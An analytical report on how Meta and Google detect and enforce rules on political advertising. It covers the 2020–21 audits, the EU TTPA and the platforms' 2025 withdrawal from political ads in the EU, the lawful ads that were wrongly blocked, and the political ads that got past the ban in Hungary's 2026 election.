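The audit found that Facebook missed 45% of ads from clearly political pages in Malaysia, 37% in North Macedonia and 34% in Argentina, but only 0.85% in the US. In The Brussels Times' *Facebook very poor at distinguishing political ads, KU Leuven researchers find*, one of the researchers suggested that Facebook had optimised its system for English, since it also did well in New Zealand. Edelson attributed the differences to keyword lists, which require knowledge of a country's politics that Facebook had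 not paid to acquire everywhere.

These percentages include declared ads in the denominator, so they reflect advertisers' honesty as well as Facebook's detection. Among undeclared ads, Facebook caught 416 of 11,356 (3.7%) from clearly political US pages and 5,594 of 111,617 (5.0%) from political pages in the rest of the world. By this measure, its detection after launch was slightly worse in the US.

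The low US miss rate must therefore come mainly from an earlier stage. American advertisers may have been more willing to declare their ads, or Facebook's initial review may have stopped more undeclared ads and led advertisers to declare them. It is unclear from the data how much each contributed. Le Pochat and colleagues also caution that ongoing elections in some countries and the prominence of particular pages may have affected the comparison.

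In Brazil's 2020 municipal elections, Facebook missed 7,607 ads from candidates and parties, 1.6% of their total. These advertisers had supplied registration numbers that Facebook could have checked against the electoral court's official list.

### Facebook's reply

A Meta spokesperson said that the "vast majority" of the political ads in the audit had been properly disclosed and labelled, and that the findings suggested potential issues with "less than 5 percent of all political ads". The company also said it offered more transparency about political advertising than television, radio or any other digital ad platform. According to the technology news site Protocol, Meta did not directly contest any of the findings it was shown.

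The 5% figure is consistent with the audit. The 189,641 ads on which Facebook acted or should have acted make up 4.4% of all ads that an advertiser, Facebook or the researchers classed as political. Advertisers declared the other 95.6% themselves. Meta's reply describes how well the whole system worked, including advertisers' own declarations, whereas the audit tested how Facebook handled ads that advertisers had not declared.

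The spokesperson also told Protocol that even overtly political figures have to disclose each ad individually. This helps explain how a party that usually complied could still run undeclared ads, but not why Facebook failed to notice that the ads came from a party.

Relations between Facebook and Edelson's team were already poor. Earlier in 2021, the company had cut the team off from its platform over a browser plug-in that collected ads and targeting data from volunteers.

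### An experiment on review before launch

In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) tested how ads are reviewed before they appear, a step the larger audit could not observe. Between 17 September and 10 October 2018, seven volunteers submitted 477 ads to Facebook and Google. None of the ads was about the US midterm elections that November, but each had a feature that could cause confusion.

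Some of the ads promoted music albums by artists who shared a surname with a candidate. The researchers chose this test after reports that Facebook had treated Bush's Beans as political because of its name. Other ads invited people to a Veterans Day parade or told them to visit a national park "before it's destroyed by climate change". Software generated the ads from public data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting results.

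Google blocked none of its 239 ads. Facebook blocked 10 of 238, or 4.2%, but the rate depended heavily on the type of ad:

| Ad submitted to Facebook | Blocked | Submitted | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Album by an artist with a candidate's surname | 1 | 157 | 0.6% |
| Veterans Day parade | 2 | 41 | 4.9% |
| National park | 7 | 40 | 17.5% |

Facebook made few errors over shared names and many more over topics that resembled political issues. The park ads are the least clear-cut test, because Facebook listed the environment as a social issue and the ads' wording assumed a point that some Americans dispute. Matias and colleagues appealed two of the ten decisions, and Facebook reversed both.

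The 4.2% is the share of permitted ads that Facebook blocked, while the 55% in the later audit is the share of flagged ads that were not political, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 4.2% probably overstates the risk to an ordinary advertiser because it comes from ads designed to be confusing.

Google's perfect score could mean that its system was more accurate, that its rules were narrower, or that it barely enforced them. Submitting real campaign ads could have distinguished these possibilities, but the lead researchers worked for a university whose charitable status barred it from electioneering, so the experiment measured only overblocking.

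### How far people agree on what is political

An audit needs a correct answer to compare each decision with, and the auditors had trouble finding one. Even after consulting Facebook's definition and discussing their differences, they could not agree on 23% of the flagged ads, including a property listing in which a candidate's yard sign happened to be visible. They disagreed on only 5% of declared ads, most of which concerned politicians or elections, so the hard cases were concentrated among the ads that Facebook had to judge for itself.

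In *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads*, Sosnovik and Goga studied disagreement among ordinary users over which ads are political. They used 54,600 Facebook ads that ProPublica had collected through a browser extension between June 2018 and May 2020. Volunteers who installed the extension could mark the ads they saw as political or not, with no instructions on how to decide. Each ad in the study had at least three votes.

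On more than half of the ads, at least one volunteer disagreed with the others:

| Volunteers' votes | Number of ads | Share that advertisers declared political |
|---|---|---|
| All said political | 26,000 | 96% |
| At least half said political | 19,700 | 93% |
| A minority said political | 7,600 | 74% |
| None said political | 1,300 | 100% |

The last figure is an artefact of how ProPublica selected the ads, since it shared only those that had a disclaimer or at least one political vote. This removed most of the ads that everyone would have agreed were not political, so the sample shows more disagreement than there would be across Facebook as a whole. But volunteers could see the "Paid for by" disclaimer on 93% of the ads, which may have made them agree more than they otherwise would have.

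To find out what the disputes were about, Sosnovik and Goga paid workers to identify the topics of 2,300 ads without showing them the disclaimer. Of the declared ads that every volunteer had called political, 86% were about a political figure, a party or an election. Of those that only a minority had called political, 75% were about social issues. Many of these came from charities. Two-thirds of the volunteers considered an undeclared World Food Programme petition on food for Yemen political. None thought the same of an ad that ChildFund International had declared, about a girl who "wants a childhood free of worry".

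Using experts doesn't solve the problem, since people also disagree about which issue an ad addresses. In *On Detecting Policy-Related Political Ads* (2023), crowd workers and experts labelled ads from the 2022 French election. Experts agreed with the workers on 84% of the ads that workers had labelled as cultural policy, but only 39% of those labelled as social policy.

These disagreements also affect automated detection, because classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Sosnovik and Goga trained four classifiers, each on a different set of political examples from advertisers or volunteers. All four did well on ads that everyone considered political and worse on disputed ones. Any two agreed on 82% to 97% of the ads they identified as political. Whichever set of labels a company trains its system on, some advertisers will still reasonably think the system is wrong.

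Disagreement over which ads are political doesn't account for most of the errors found in the Facebook audit. The 55% figure excludes disputed ads, and the missed ads came from parties, candidates and officials, when the rule covered all ads from these groups. Disagreement matters most for issue ads, where it limits how accurate any system can be shown to be.

### Evasion and weak penalties

*A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, an earlier study by Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, shows what deliberate evasion can look like. It covers 3.7 million US ads from the library's first year, May 2018 to June 2019. Of these, 357,099 ran without naming a payer until Facebook caught them, and advertisers spent at least $37 million on them. More than half of the pages in the library, 68,879, had never named a payer for any political ad.

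Many of these advertisers probably misunderstood the rules. To look for more deliberate concealment, Edelson and colleagues searched for groups of pages that ran nearly identical ads without declaring a connection. They found 172 groups and checked each by hand. Most were fairly innocent, such as local branches of the same charity. Sixteen, which had spent $3.8 million in total, appeared to be invented communities.

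One of these groups consisted of 23 pages with names such as "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots". The pages began with mostly apolitical posts for a local or social group, then added liberal political content, often on several pages at once. Each page named itself as the payer, which concealed who was behind the ads. The ads were declared as political, so a system that looked only for undeclared ads would have passed them.

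The study also sampled 300 ads that Facebook had already removed from the library and found that 79% did not meet Facebook's criteria for inclusion. Le Pochat and colleagues cite this as support for their own 55%, but the comparison is weak. A high share of mistakes is to be expected among removed ads, some of which were probably removed because the advertiser had objected.

Facebook did little to deter repeat offenders. According to Edelson and colleagues, it enforced the rule one ad at a time, so catching an ad had little effect on similar ones. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) also found that for 51% of moderated political ads, Facebook removed some copies and left others running.

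The later audit followed the 75 pages with the most detected ads, all of which kept advertising after being caught. Twenty-two began declaring a larger share of their ads, but for 12 of these the improvement didn't last. Another 48, mostly news aggregators, declared almost none of their ads, and Facebook kept taking ads down.

### What changes when disclosure becomes a ban

A wrong flag harms an advertiser more under a ban than under a disclosure rule, so the same level of precision results in more harm under a ban. Meta's different rules inside and outside the EU illustrate this.

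A ban also removes advertisers' reason to declare political ads, because a declared ad is rejected, whereas under a disclosure rule it can run. If advertisers in the audit had not declared just 3% of the 4.1 million ads they did declare, the known number of undeclared political ads would have nearly doubled.

The US election pause gave advertisers that incentive. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that ran only declared political ads before the election and then 71,426 undeclared ads after it. Five of the 75 pages with the most detections did this, selling T-shirts with political messages or campaigning on civil rights and the environment. Facebook caught 3% of their ads from that period. The researchers inferred from the pages' earlier ads that the 71,426 were political and did not read each one, so the total probably includes some that were not.

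The audit's headline count of missed ads also leaves out most of these ads. It covers only politicians, parties and similar bodies, so it includes just 10,940 ads from US pages over the whole seven months. The advertisers who kept running ads through the pause were largely outside that group, so Facebook could not have found them by checking a list of candidates.

The exact rates from 2020 and 2021 cannot be applied to a permanent ban, because some advertisers would leave, others would stop declaring their ads as political, and the company might invest more in detection. The simple remedy of treating every ad from a self-described political page as political would also become less reliable. Le Pochat and colleagues point out that advertisers choose their own page category, and that a party that wanted to avoid detection could pick a different one.

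## The EU withdrawal of Meta and Google, and the lawful ads it blocked

In autumn 2025, Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the European Union, which they had previously labelled. Google had announced its withdrawal in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both companies blamed the TTPA, most of which applied from 10 October 2025. YouTube, which Google owns, stopped serving political ads on 23 September, according to *Meta and Google, Don't Throw European Voters Under The Bus* (2025), a statement by the European civil-liberties network Liberties and 17 other groups. Meta's ban began on 6 October.

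The TTPA itself does not ban political ads. It bars only certain foreign sponsors, and only in the three months before a vote.

### What the TTPA requires

Under the EU's regulation, a platform must ask every advertiser whether an ad is political. If it is, the ad must carry a label naming the sponsor and any election or law it concerns. An attached notice gives the amount paid, its source and whether anyone used personal data to choose the audience.

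The advertiser is responsible for answering truthfully. The platform has to challenge an answer only if it is "manifestly erroneous", meaning the mistake is apparent from the ad, the sponsor or the context without further investigation. A faulty label does not automatically end an ad's run. The platform should first try to get the missing information from the sponsor, according to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026).

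The targeting rules are stricter. They forbid profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions, even with consent. Anyone who uses other personal data to target a political ad online must have collected it from the person concerned and obtained that person's explicit consent to use it for political advertising. These limits also apply to automated delivery, in which a platform's software picks the people most likely to respond, so they can affect an advertiser who asked only to reach adults in one city.

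An ad by anyone other than a political actor counts as political only if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law, and it must be both. Such an ad is not political if it sways an election without having been designed to. Official information from public authorities is exempt unless it is meant to influence a vote or a law, so a health ministry's campaign on preventing disease is not political advertising.

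The regulation is less clear about newspapers. Their editorial content is exempt unless an outsider pays for it, but the preamble says that political opinions "could be considered" political advertising if someone later pays to promote them.

### Two bans of different width

Google's ban covers ads by political actors and ads meant to influence elections. Meta's is wider. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* applies it to the same three categories for which the company had previously required identity checks and a disclaimer. The definitions lead to different results for ads like these:

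| Ad | Under the TTPA | Under Google's ban | Under Meta's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party asks for votes | Political, may run with a label | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A charity asks people to vote for candidates who will clean up rivers | Political, may run with a label | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| The charity argues that people should fly less, without aiming at a vote or a law | Not political | Permitted | Prohibited as a social issue ad |
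| A shop advertises solar panels at a discount | Not political | Permitted | Permitted |

The third ad is lawful and doesn't need a label under the TTPA, but Meta's rule is so broad that the company refuses it anyway. Rejecting the solar panel ad, by contrast, would be an enforcement error.

Meta and Google did not ban unpaid political posts. TikTok and Microsoft also refuse political ads. Microsoft (2025) now makes every customer declare whether a campaign is political before creating it, and stops the campaign if it is. In *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, Sifaoui (2025) used records of changes to companies' terms and found that several other platforms had tightened their rules without announcing it, in some cases outside the EU as well.

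### The companies' reasons

Google argued that the TTPA's definition could cover ads on so many issues that they would be "difficult to reliably identify at scale". Meta also complained of legal uncertainty, but it put more weight on the targeting rules. It said it could either stop selling the ads or offer a product that no longer worked for advertisers and that regulators might still reject.

The breadth of the definition explains Google's decision better than it explains Meta's. Google had applied its restrictions in the EU only to narrowly defined election ads, so the new law would have greatly enlarged the category. Meta had been classifying social issue ads for years, and its ban requires it to keep doing so.

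Meta's objection to the targeting rules is more specific. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, explains that Meta cannot guarantee that sensitive data play no part in how it delivers ads. To comply, Meta would have had to deliver political ads differently from all others, which would have made it much more important to know exactly which ads are political. Who Targets Me thinks legislators went too far by adding targeting limits to a law about transparency.

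Both companies had reason to complain of uncertainty. The European Commission published its guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days after Meta's ban began. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), they include practical examples and questions for deciding whether an ad is political. Bressanelli and Bernardi still found the criteria for issue ads "quite ad hoc". Many of the companies' critics had raised the same problem. Euronews (2025) reported that organisations had warned the Commission that the definition was ambiguous, and Eva Simon of Liberties feared that it could cover charities' advocacy and even civic discussions.

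Platforms that make mistakes can also be fined up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover for breaking the transparency rules, and up to 4% under EU data-protection law for breaking the targeting rules. Sifaoui points out that platforms used to risk only their reputation when they misclassified an ad, but now they also risk a penalty.

Who Targets Me considered a large fine very unlikely because the US treats European regulation of its technology companies as a trade issue. Ireland is mainly responsible for enforcement against Google and Meta, because both have their main EU establishment there. The TTPA sets no minimum fine, and Irish rules cap the additional penalty for a continuing breach at €1,000 a day.

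Even with a ban, the companies must identify political ads in order to reject them. EU election guidelines recommend that platforms with such bans verify ads and enforce the bans properly. In reply to a parliamentary question, Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice, said that the TTPA does not ban political advertising and that the Commission was monitoring the effects of the companies' decisions. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google help the AfD"), Dachwitz (2026) calls the withdrawal a calculated choice to avoid complying.

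### Newsrooms and fact-checkers

In its first weeks, Meta's ban affected advertisers who were not campaigning for anyone. CJR's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) describes what happened at three French publications. La Croix, a Catholic daily, had all its campaigns blocked. Vert, a small outlet that covers ecology, relied on Instagram to reach readers. The marketing director at XXI, a quarterly magazine, said that one flagged ad could paralyse the whole account.

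The newsrooms said Meta had rejected ads for a gardening story, an article about Notre-Dame and the launch of a new issue. Unless the wording contained something CJR doesn't mention, these ads fell outside Meta's rule and Meta was wrong to reject them.

Ads for political journalism are harder to classify. According to CJR, Meta's system reacted to trigger words, and Meta advised publishers to rewrite headlines such as "What's the future of public healthcare?" That headline is about a social issue but doesn't advocate a position. Julie Lelièvre, who runs marketing at Vert, objected that a newsroom "can cover an issue without endorsing it". If Meta's rule covers only ads that try to influence opinion, many such headlines should be allowed. A system that relies on trigger words will have trouble distinguishing them from advocacy. The wrongly flagged Covid-19 ads in the 2020 audit had already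 suggested this problem.

The Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf had a similar start. Jordi Ilić, who handles its social media, told SEE Check for *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* that Meta at first approved none of its ads. Faktograf changed its approach and got campaigns running again. By early 2026 Meta was approving most of its ads about Croatian and European politics, but not those about US politics, particularly ads about President Trump. Meta rejected every ad for Faktograf's articles analysing his threats towards Greenland.

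The two sets of decisions seem inconsistent. If the ban covers ads for articles about politicians, Meta should not have approved the ads about European politics, and if it doesn't, Meta should have allowed the Greenland ads. Meta's system may have detected Trump's name more reliably than the names of Croatian politicians, but SEE Check had no evidence from inside the company.

### How certification counted against advertisers

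Before the ban, French newsrooms that wanted to promote political stories had to get Meta's certification for political, electoral and social issue ads. Some spent months obtaining it and assumed it would also help them comply with the new EU law. CJR reports that Meta automatically filtered out certified accounts when the ban took effect. La Croix's ads came back after it removed its certification label.

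Meta had required advertisers to be certified before running political ads, so it had a list of those who had wanted to run them. Who Targets Me had predicted that Meta would use this list to enforce the ban. The list helps identify parties and candidates, most of whom had certified, but it also includes publishers that needed certification for a few of their ads and used the same account to sell subscriptions.

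Suppose two environmental magazines promoted articles about nuclear power on Meta in 2024. One certified its account and declared the ads, while the other ignored the rule and wasn't caught. If Meta blocks accounts because they were certified, the first magazine can't run any ads there from October 2025, even for its Christmas subscription offer. The second can keep advertising until Meta objects to a particular ad, but only because it broke the earlier rule.

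Advertisers can also escape the filter easily. La Croix dropped the label without changing its journalism, and a party could drop it too. In their audit, Le Pochat and colleagues had criticised Facebook for ignoring obvious information about who was advertising. Filtering by certification uses such information, but it singles out advertisers who cooperated, whether or not they are political actors. If Meta allows political ads in the EU again, publishers will have reason to hesitate before certifying.

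The evidence for this mechanism comes from the newsrooms, and CJR gives no explanation from Meta. La Croix also successfully appealed some rejections, so removing the label may not account for every ad that returned.

### Charities and public bodies

In 2025, before the ban began, Who Targets Me warned that charities would lose access to the ads they spent millions a year on to find donors. It named Médecins Sans Frontières, UNICEF and the Red Cross, which were raising money for Gaza. Liberties added a problem specific to EU countries where taxpayers can assign a percentage of their tax to a charity, because charities there compete for this money through short ad campaigns.

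Whether Meta's rule covers a charity's appeal depends on the appeal's wording and on how Meta defines a social issue. Volunteers in Sosnovik and Goga's study disagreed about this kind of ad, such as a petition on food for Yemen. If Meta rejects an appeal because the text argues for a ceasefire, it may be applying its rule correctly, but the charity still loses a lawful ad that may not count as political under the TTPA.

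Who Targets Me expected national and local governments to have similar trouble promoting public health programmes, media literacy or a new park. It also said that Meta's systems already wrongly classified thousands of ads and advertisers as political each year, including solar panel installers, as well as musicians and authors who advertise under their own names.

These statements about charities and public bodies are forecasts, and neither organisation documents a particular appeal or health campaign that Meta rejected after 6 October. The newsrooms and Faktograf describe actual rejections, but their evidence is testimony. Advertisers whose ads ran normally had little reason to contact a journalist, and the French accounts come from the first weeks, when Meta may still have been adjusting its system. CJR says that the ban caught "thousands" of promotional posts from news outlets, but gives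 no source for the number and no total to compare it with. The accounts show that Meta blocked permitted ads, but none of them, including SEE Check's from 2026, counts how many it rejected or how many appeals succeeded, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Who lost reach

The Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025 came about three weeks after Meta's ban began. Denk, a small party that mainly represents minority communities, had used Facebook to reach people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous. Its head of communications, Bilal Gacha, told Bloomberg that Meta had created a "level playing field" online, which had now disappeared (*Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban*, 2025).

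Denk might have lost some of this even if Meta had kept selling political ads in the EU. Interests such as these can be proxies for ethnic origin, and the TTPA forbids profiling based on ethnic data. Even if a regulator had accepted the targeting, users would have had to consent to it. But Denk could still have bought ads that did not rely on personal data under the TTPA, whereas Meta's ban removed every paid option on Facebook and Instagram.

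In *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, examined party spending on Meta ads in ten EU countries. Centre-left and centre-right parties together accounted for at least half of the spending in eight of them, and at least 70% in Germany and Denmark. Parties that spent more also tended to win more votes, but AlgoSoc attributes this largely to big parties having more money, since research has found that political ads have fairly small effects.

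AlgoSoc's article argues that a ban does not help small parties by taking a tool away from their larger rivals, though these figures could suggest that it does. Large parties can still pay for television, print and billboards, and they get more news coverage. Parties for pensioners, animal rights or a region had used targeted ads to find their scattered supporters, and a candidate for mayor could limit her ads to the city where she was running. An ordinary post may do well with people who live elsewhere and can't vote for her.

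The article also examined targeting in more than 113 elections around the world. In the median election, only 7.06% of spending went on ads with three or more targeting criteria. Most ads used one criterion, usually location. The elaborate profiling that the TTPA was meant to control was therefore a small part of what the companies stopped selling. Compliance may still have been difficult for Meta, because its automated delivery uses personal data even when an advertiser chooses only a location.

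Ad spending in Germany suggests that the withdrawal hurt the far-right AfD's rivals more than the AfD. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) puts ad spending by parties and other political groups at about €14 million for the final three months of the 2025 federal campaign. The AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the CDU and SPD each spent about five times as much. In the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, all the parties had almost no paid reach online, although a few hundred ads mentioning them got past Meta's ban.

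Who Targets Me concludes that the loss of ads probably helped shape the result in Saxony-Anhalt. Its figures show that the AfD had less paid reach to lose, but not how many votes this changed, and the small effects cited by AlgoSoc are a reason for caution. The AfD also gained attention through unpaid posts and sympathetic influencers, which it would have had without the ban.

The Dutch and German evidence is compatible, because a party's size matters less than how it reaches people. Denk was small and depended on ads, while the AfD did well with few ads. As in the US in 2020, the ban did not limit unpaid reach, so it favoured those who already had a lot of it. AlgoSoc's article gives the example of a Dutch far-right meme page that used AI to make racist images. The page attracted more total engagement on Facebook than any national politician's page, until journalists revealed that two members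 of parliament ran it.

### Google's archive and the missing records

Google also removed seven years of political ads from its EU archive. The company had said that older election ads would stay public, but Bressanelli and Bernardi found that its political archive no longer listed the EU as a supported region. Some of the ads may remain in Google's general ad library, but researchers can no longer search the political ads as a collection, which they would need to do to compare campaigns before and after the ban.

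The TTPA was supposed to give the public a better archive by requiring a European repository that keeps online political ads for seven years, with their sponsors and costs. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the Commission adopted the technical rules on 9 April 2026 and launched a pilot version on 12 October 2026. Meta's ban had been in force for a year when the pilot launched.

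In the meantime, outsiders relied partly on what campaigns reported about themselves. AlgoSoc's article examined 65 campaigns from the Dutch election and found that only 43 said which media they had used. The three largest of the other 22 spent more than €3.2 million in total, including €2.4 million by the liberal party D66. Few of the disclosures included the ads or explained how the campaign had chosen its audience.

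Even a finished repository will have gaps if platforms refuse political ads. A political ad that a platform fails to catch runs as an ordinary commercial ad, without a political label or the sponsor information the TTPA requires. Bressanelli and Bernardi argue that the Commission should make platforms add such ads to the repository once someone identifies them.

### Proposals for undoing the withdrawal

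Liberties wants Google and Meta to return to the market without personal profiling and, whether or not they return, to let charities run advocacy and fundraising campaigns. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) would also change the law to exempt charities' campaigns that pose no risk to elections. Another suggestion is for each country to publish a list of political topics before an election. Reviewers would then have a definite list to apply, but Bressanelli and Bernardi warn that a government could choose the topics to suit itself.

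Who Targets Me proposes that regulators tolerate a reasonable number of errors from a platform that accepts political ads and follows the law. A platform that bans political ads would risk large penalties for any it failed to stop. This would make a ban less attractive, but a company that kept its ban would have even more reason to reject ads it was unsure about, which would hurt advertisers like Vert and Faktograf.

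The TTPA requires the Commission to review the law within two years of each European Parliament election, the last of which was in June 2024. In September 2026, Who Targets Me saw little interest in the EU in reopening the law, and doubted that Google and Meta would return even if legislators relaxed the rules. Dachwitz would rather politicians discussed how to make social media more democratic than when they can start buying ads again.

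## Hungary's 2026 election: political ads that passed the ban

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 is the best-documented test of how well the EU bans kept political ads out. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010 and spent more on Google and Meta ads during the 2024 European Parliament campaign than any other party in the EU. In the first nine months of 2025, advertisers in Hungary spent about €10.6 million on political ads on the two companies' platforms. In *The Houdini Ads*, Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) at Political Capital, a Budapest institute, calculated that government agencies, Fidesz politicians and their allies paid 87% of it.

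The Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz therefore predicted in *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (2025) that the end of political ads could matter more in Hungary than anywhere else in the EU.

### What the ban achieved

Most of this advertising stopped. Hunyadi and colleagues found that by December 2025 most big political advertisers had no active ads, or only ads with much less political content. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief for the European Digital Media Observatory based on Lakmusz's work, also describes a clear fall in volume from earlier elections. The size of the fall is unknown because Google published no spending data fit for analysis after 22 September 2025, and Meta published none after 27 September, according to Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025*.

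In the US in 2020 and later in Germany, bans seem to have favoured politicians who could already reach many people without ads. In Hungary, the opposition had that advantage. Candidates of Tisza, the main opposition party, had fewer followers than Fidesz candidates, but their posts drew twice as many reactions, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026).

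Fidesz tried to make up for the lost ads by organising its supporters. Its online "Fight Club" had about 60,000 members, and politicians and influencers told them which posts to react to. Political Capital found that such networks increased Fidesz's reach only modestly and paid ads had worked much better. Tisza won the election, but none of the studies estimated how many votes the ban changed.

### How researchers found the remaining ads

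Political Capital searched Meta's ad library for ads by advertisers it already knew. In 2026 it started with the pages of Fidesz's 106 constituency candidates. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 of the candidates placed 181 ads between January 1 and 25. Meta classified 19 of the ads as political and removed them after they had started running, but did not remove the other 162.

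A second count covered 407 pages belonging to politicians and organisations linked to Fidesz, Tisza or the Democratic Coalition (DK), a smaller opposition party. Between 1 January and 11 February these pages launched 457 ads, 456 of them from Fidesz-linked pages.

Liberties drew on such counts in three briefs for the European Commission. The first, *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025), covers the weeks around the start of the bans. The second (2026), which has the same title, covers the months up to 20 February, and the third (2026) covers the official campaign up to 11 April. All three discuss Meta and Google, and the second and third also cover TikTok. The briefs mostly combine the work of Hungarian journalists and researchers, but Liberties also did some checks itself.

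*The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues from Political Capital and Alliance4Europe, a civil-society group, looked more closely at removals. The team collected every ad from four anonymous Facebook pages and recorded what Meta, Google and TikTok did about items that Hungarian monitors reported to them.

The main counts all concern Meta:

| Pages examined | Dates | Ads found | Share Meta classified as political |
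|---|---|---|---|
| 106 Fidesz constituency candidates | 1–25 January 2026 | 181 | 10% |
| 407 pages linked to Fidesz, Tisza or DK | 1 January–11 February 2026 | 457 | 31% of the Fidesz ads by 13 February, 71% by 16 February |
| Three pages promoting the justice minister, Bence Tuzson | 9 October 2025–26 January 2026 | 1,257 | 4% |
| National Resistance Movement, a pro-government group | 10 October–4 December 2025 | 76 | 62% |
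| Four anonymous pages targeting Tuzson's constituency | 16 January–10 April 2026 | 662 | Most, eventually |

Political Capital supplied data for every row, so agreement between the studies is not independent confirmation. The studies measure violations that Meta missed in Hungary, but not how many permitted ads it removed.

The January figure depends on counting every ad from a candidate's page as political. Zsolt Papp, a Fidesz candidate, advertised a video about a salt cave in a local town. Meta's English-language rule covers any ad by or about a candidate, so it prohibits this one. But Liberties noted in its second brief that the Hungarian version can be read as covering candidates' ads only if they aim to influence an election. Under that reading, some of the 162 ads were permitted. Liberties thought Meta's decisions fitted the narrower reading better, but could not tell whether the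 difference between the two versions was deliberate or a poor translation.

Neither version explains all of Meta's decisions. Meta removed an ad by another candidate, Zita Kelei, about a poll that predicted a Fidesz victory. Six days later she advertised a similar post about a survey, and that ad ran.

The 162 is also a count from a single point in time, and Meta may have classified many of those ads as political later. In the larger count, which overlaps with this one, the share of Fidesz ads that Meta had classified as political rose from 31% to 71% in three days. Meta's detection had apparently improved since the 2020–21 audit, when Facebook caught about 5% of undeclared ads on clearly political pages within 14 days. But the 71% includes ads that Meta recognised only after they had run for some time, so it is a poor measure of how many people saw them.

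### Why almost all the ads came from Fidesz

The search method does not explain the 456-to-1 split, because the researchers monitored more opposition pages than Fidesz pages. Of the 407 pages, 174 were affiliated with Fidesz. Tisza's pages ran no ads and DK's ran one.

Part of the explanation is that Tisza had never depended on ads the way Fidesz had. *The Houdini Ads* puts Tisza's spending on Meta's platforms at roughly €130,000 for the first nine months of 2025. Lakmusz looked up the Tisza challengers of the four busiest Fidesz advertisers and found no paid ads by any of these challengers. A party that reaches its audience for free gives up little by obeying a ban, so Tisza's record doesn't show what it would have done if it had needed ads.

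Most Fidesz-linked advertisers chose to stop running political ads. All 456 ads came from just 20 of the 174 Fidesz pages, and some of those pages kept buying ads after Meta started removing their ads.

The other counts can't be used to compare the parties, because the researchers chose those advertisers deliberately. Hunyadi and colleagues picked the National Resistance Movement, for example, for its AI-generated videos and large audience. Parties in other EU countries also got ads past the ban. Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"* reports that University of Amsterdam researchers read about 7,000 Dutch-language ads by hand before the local elections of March 2026. More than 500 came from parties or local candidates, and many stayed online for almost a week. *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that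 Meta and TikTok repeatedly sold ads to candidates before Cyprus's May 2026 election, often through the candidates' official accounts.

### Ways past the filters

Some advertisers removed details that a filter might recognise. In October 2025 the Hungarian government ran a campaign against tax rises that it said its opponents were planning. Street billboards showed Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, but the version on Meta did not.

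The National Resistance Movement, one of whose founders stood on Fidesz's national list, ran a cartoon in which a fox warns animals living beside the river Tisza that they will have to pay a new property tax. Hungarian voters would recognise the references to the opposition party Tisza and to a government claim about its tax plans. A filter that looks for politicians' names and faces would find none in the cartoon.

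Other videos by the group were openly political. One used AI to show Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader, in a straitjacket. Political Capital believes AI-generated videos pass Meta's filters more easily than other content. That is plausible, but none of the studies compared AI-generated videos with ordinary campaign videos, and many of the candidates' ordinary videos also got through.

**Proxy organisations** let a campaign advertise without using a candidate's own page. The three pages promoting Tuzson presented themselves as lifestyle, light entertainment or regional news. Meta classified only 45 of their 1,257 ads as political. On TikTok, a civil association founded by a Fidesz candidate ran an ad featuring her that reached more than 200,000 users. Liberties' second brief says TikTok let the ad through because it came from the association's account rather than hers.

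**Recruitment ads** asked people to join a group, not to vote for anyone. Researchers found more than 620 ads by the company behind the Digital Civic Circles, a network Orbán started to mobilise supporters. Many ran after Meta's ban took effect. The ads led to forms that collected personal data, and contact details let a movement reach people again without buying more ads. The text can be as bland as "Join the Digital Civic Circle!", so recognising the ad as political requires knowing what the group is for. Neither Google nor Meta classified these ads as political.

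Google's public archive sorts ads by topic, but it listed political ads under unrelated topics. Hunyadi and colleagues found the slogan "The West's puppets want to raise taxes" under both "Beauty and Personal Care" and "Arts and Entertainment". Google assigned these labels, so they are evidence of poor classification rather than a trick by advertisers. The researchers suggested that Google's software might be inaccurate in a small language such as Hungarian, or that Google had deliberately narrowed its political category.

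Some advertisers posed as the opposition. Two of the four anonymous pages promoted candidates of DK and the Two-Tailed Dog Party, another small party, while attacking the Tisza candidate. Both parties denied any connection to the pages. Voltsichina and colleagues think the aim was most likely to split the opposition vote and help Fidesz, but nobody has identified who ran the pages.

### Why late removal leaves most of the reach

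Removing an ad prevents only future views. For example, an ad that would reach 100,000 accounts at an even pace over four days will already have reached 75,000 if Meta removes it after three. If the advertiser then launches an identical copy, the remaining 25,000 may see it too.

Of the 47 National Resistance Movement ads that Meta had removed by early December, ten had run for less than an hour and 18 for at least a week. The group ran one video ad in 30 versions that differed only in target audience. Meta classified 21 of them as political and took no action on the other nine.

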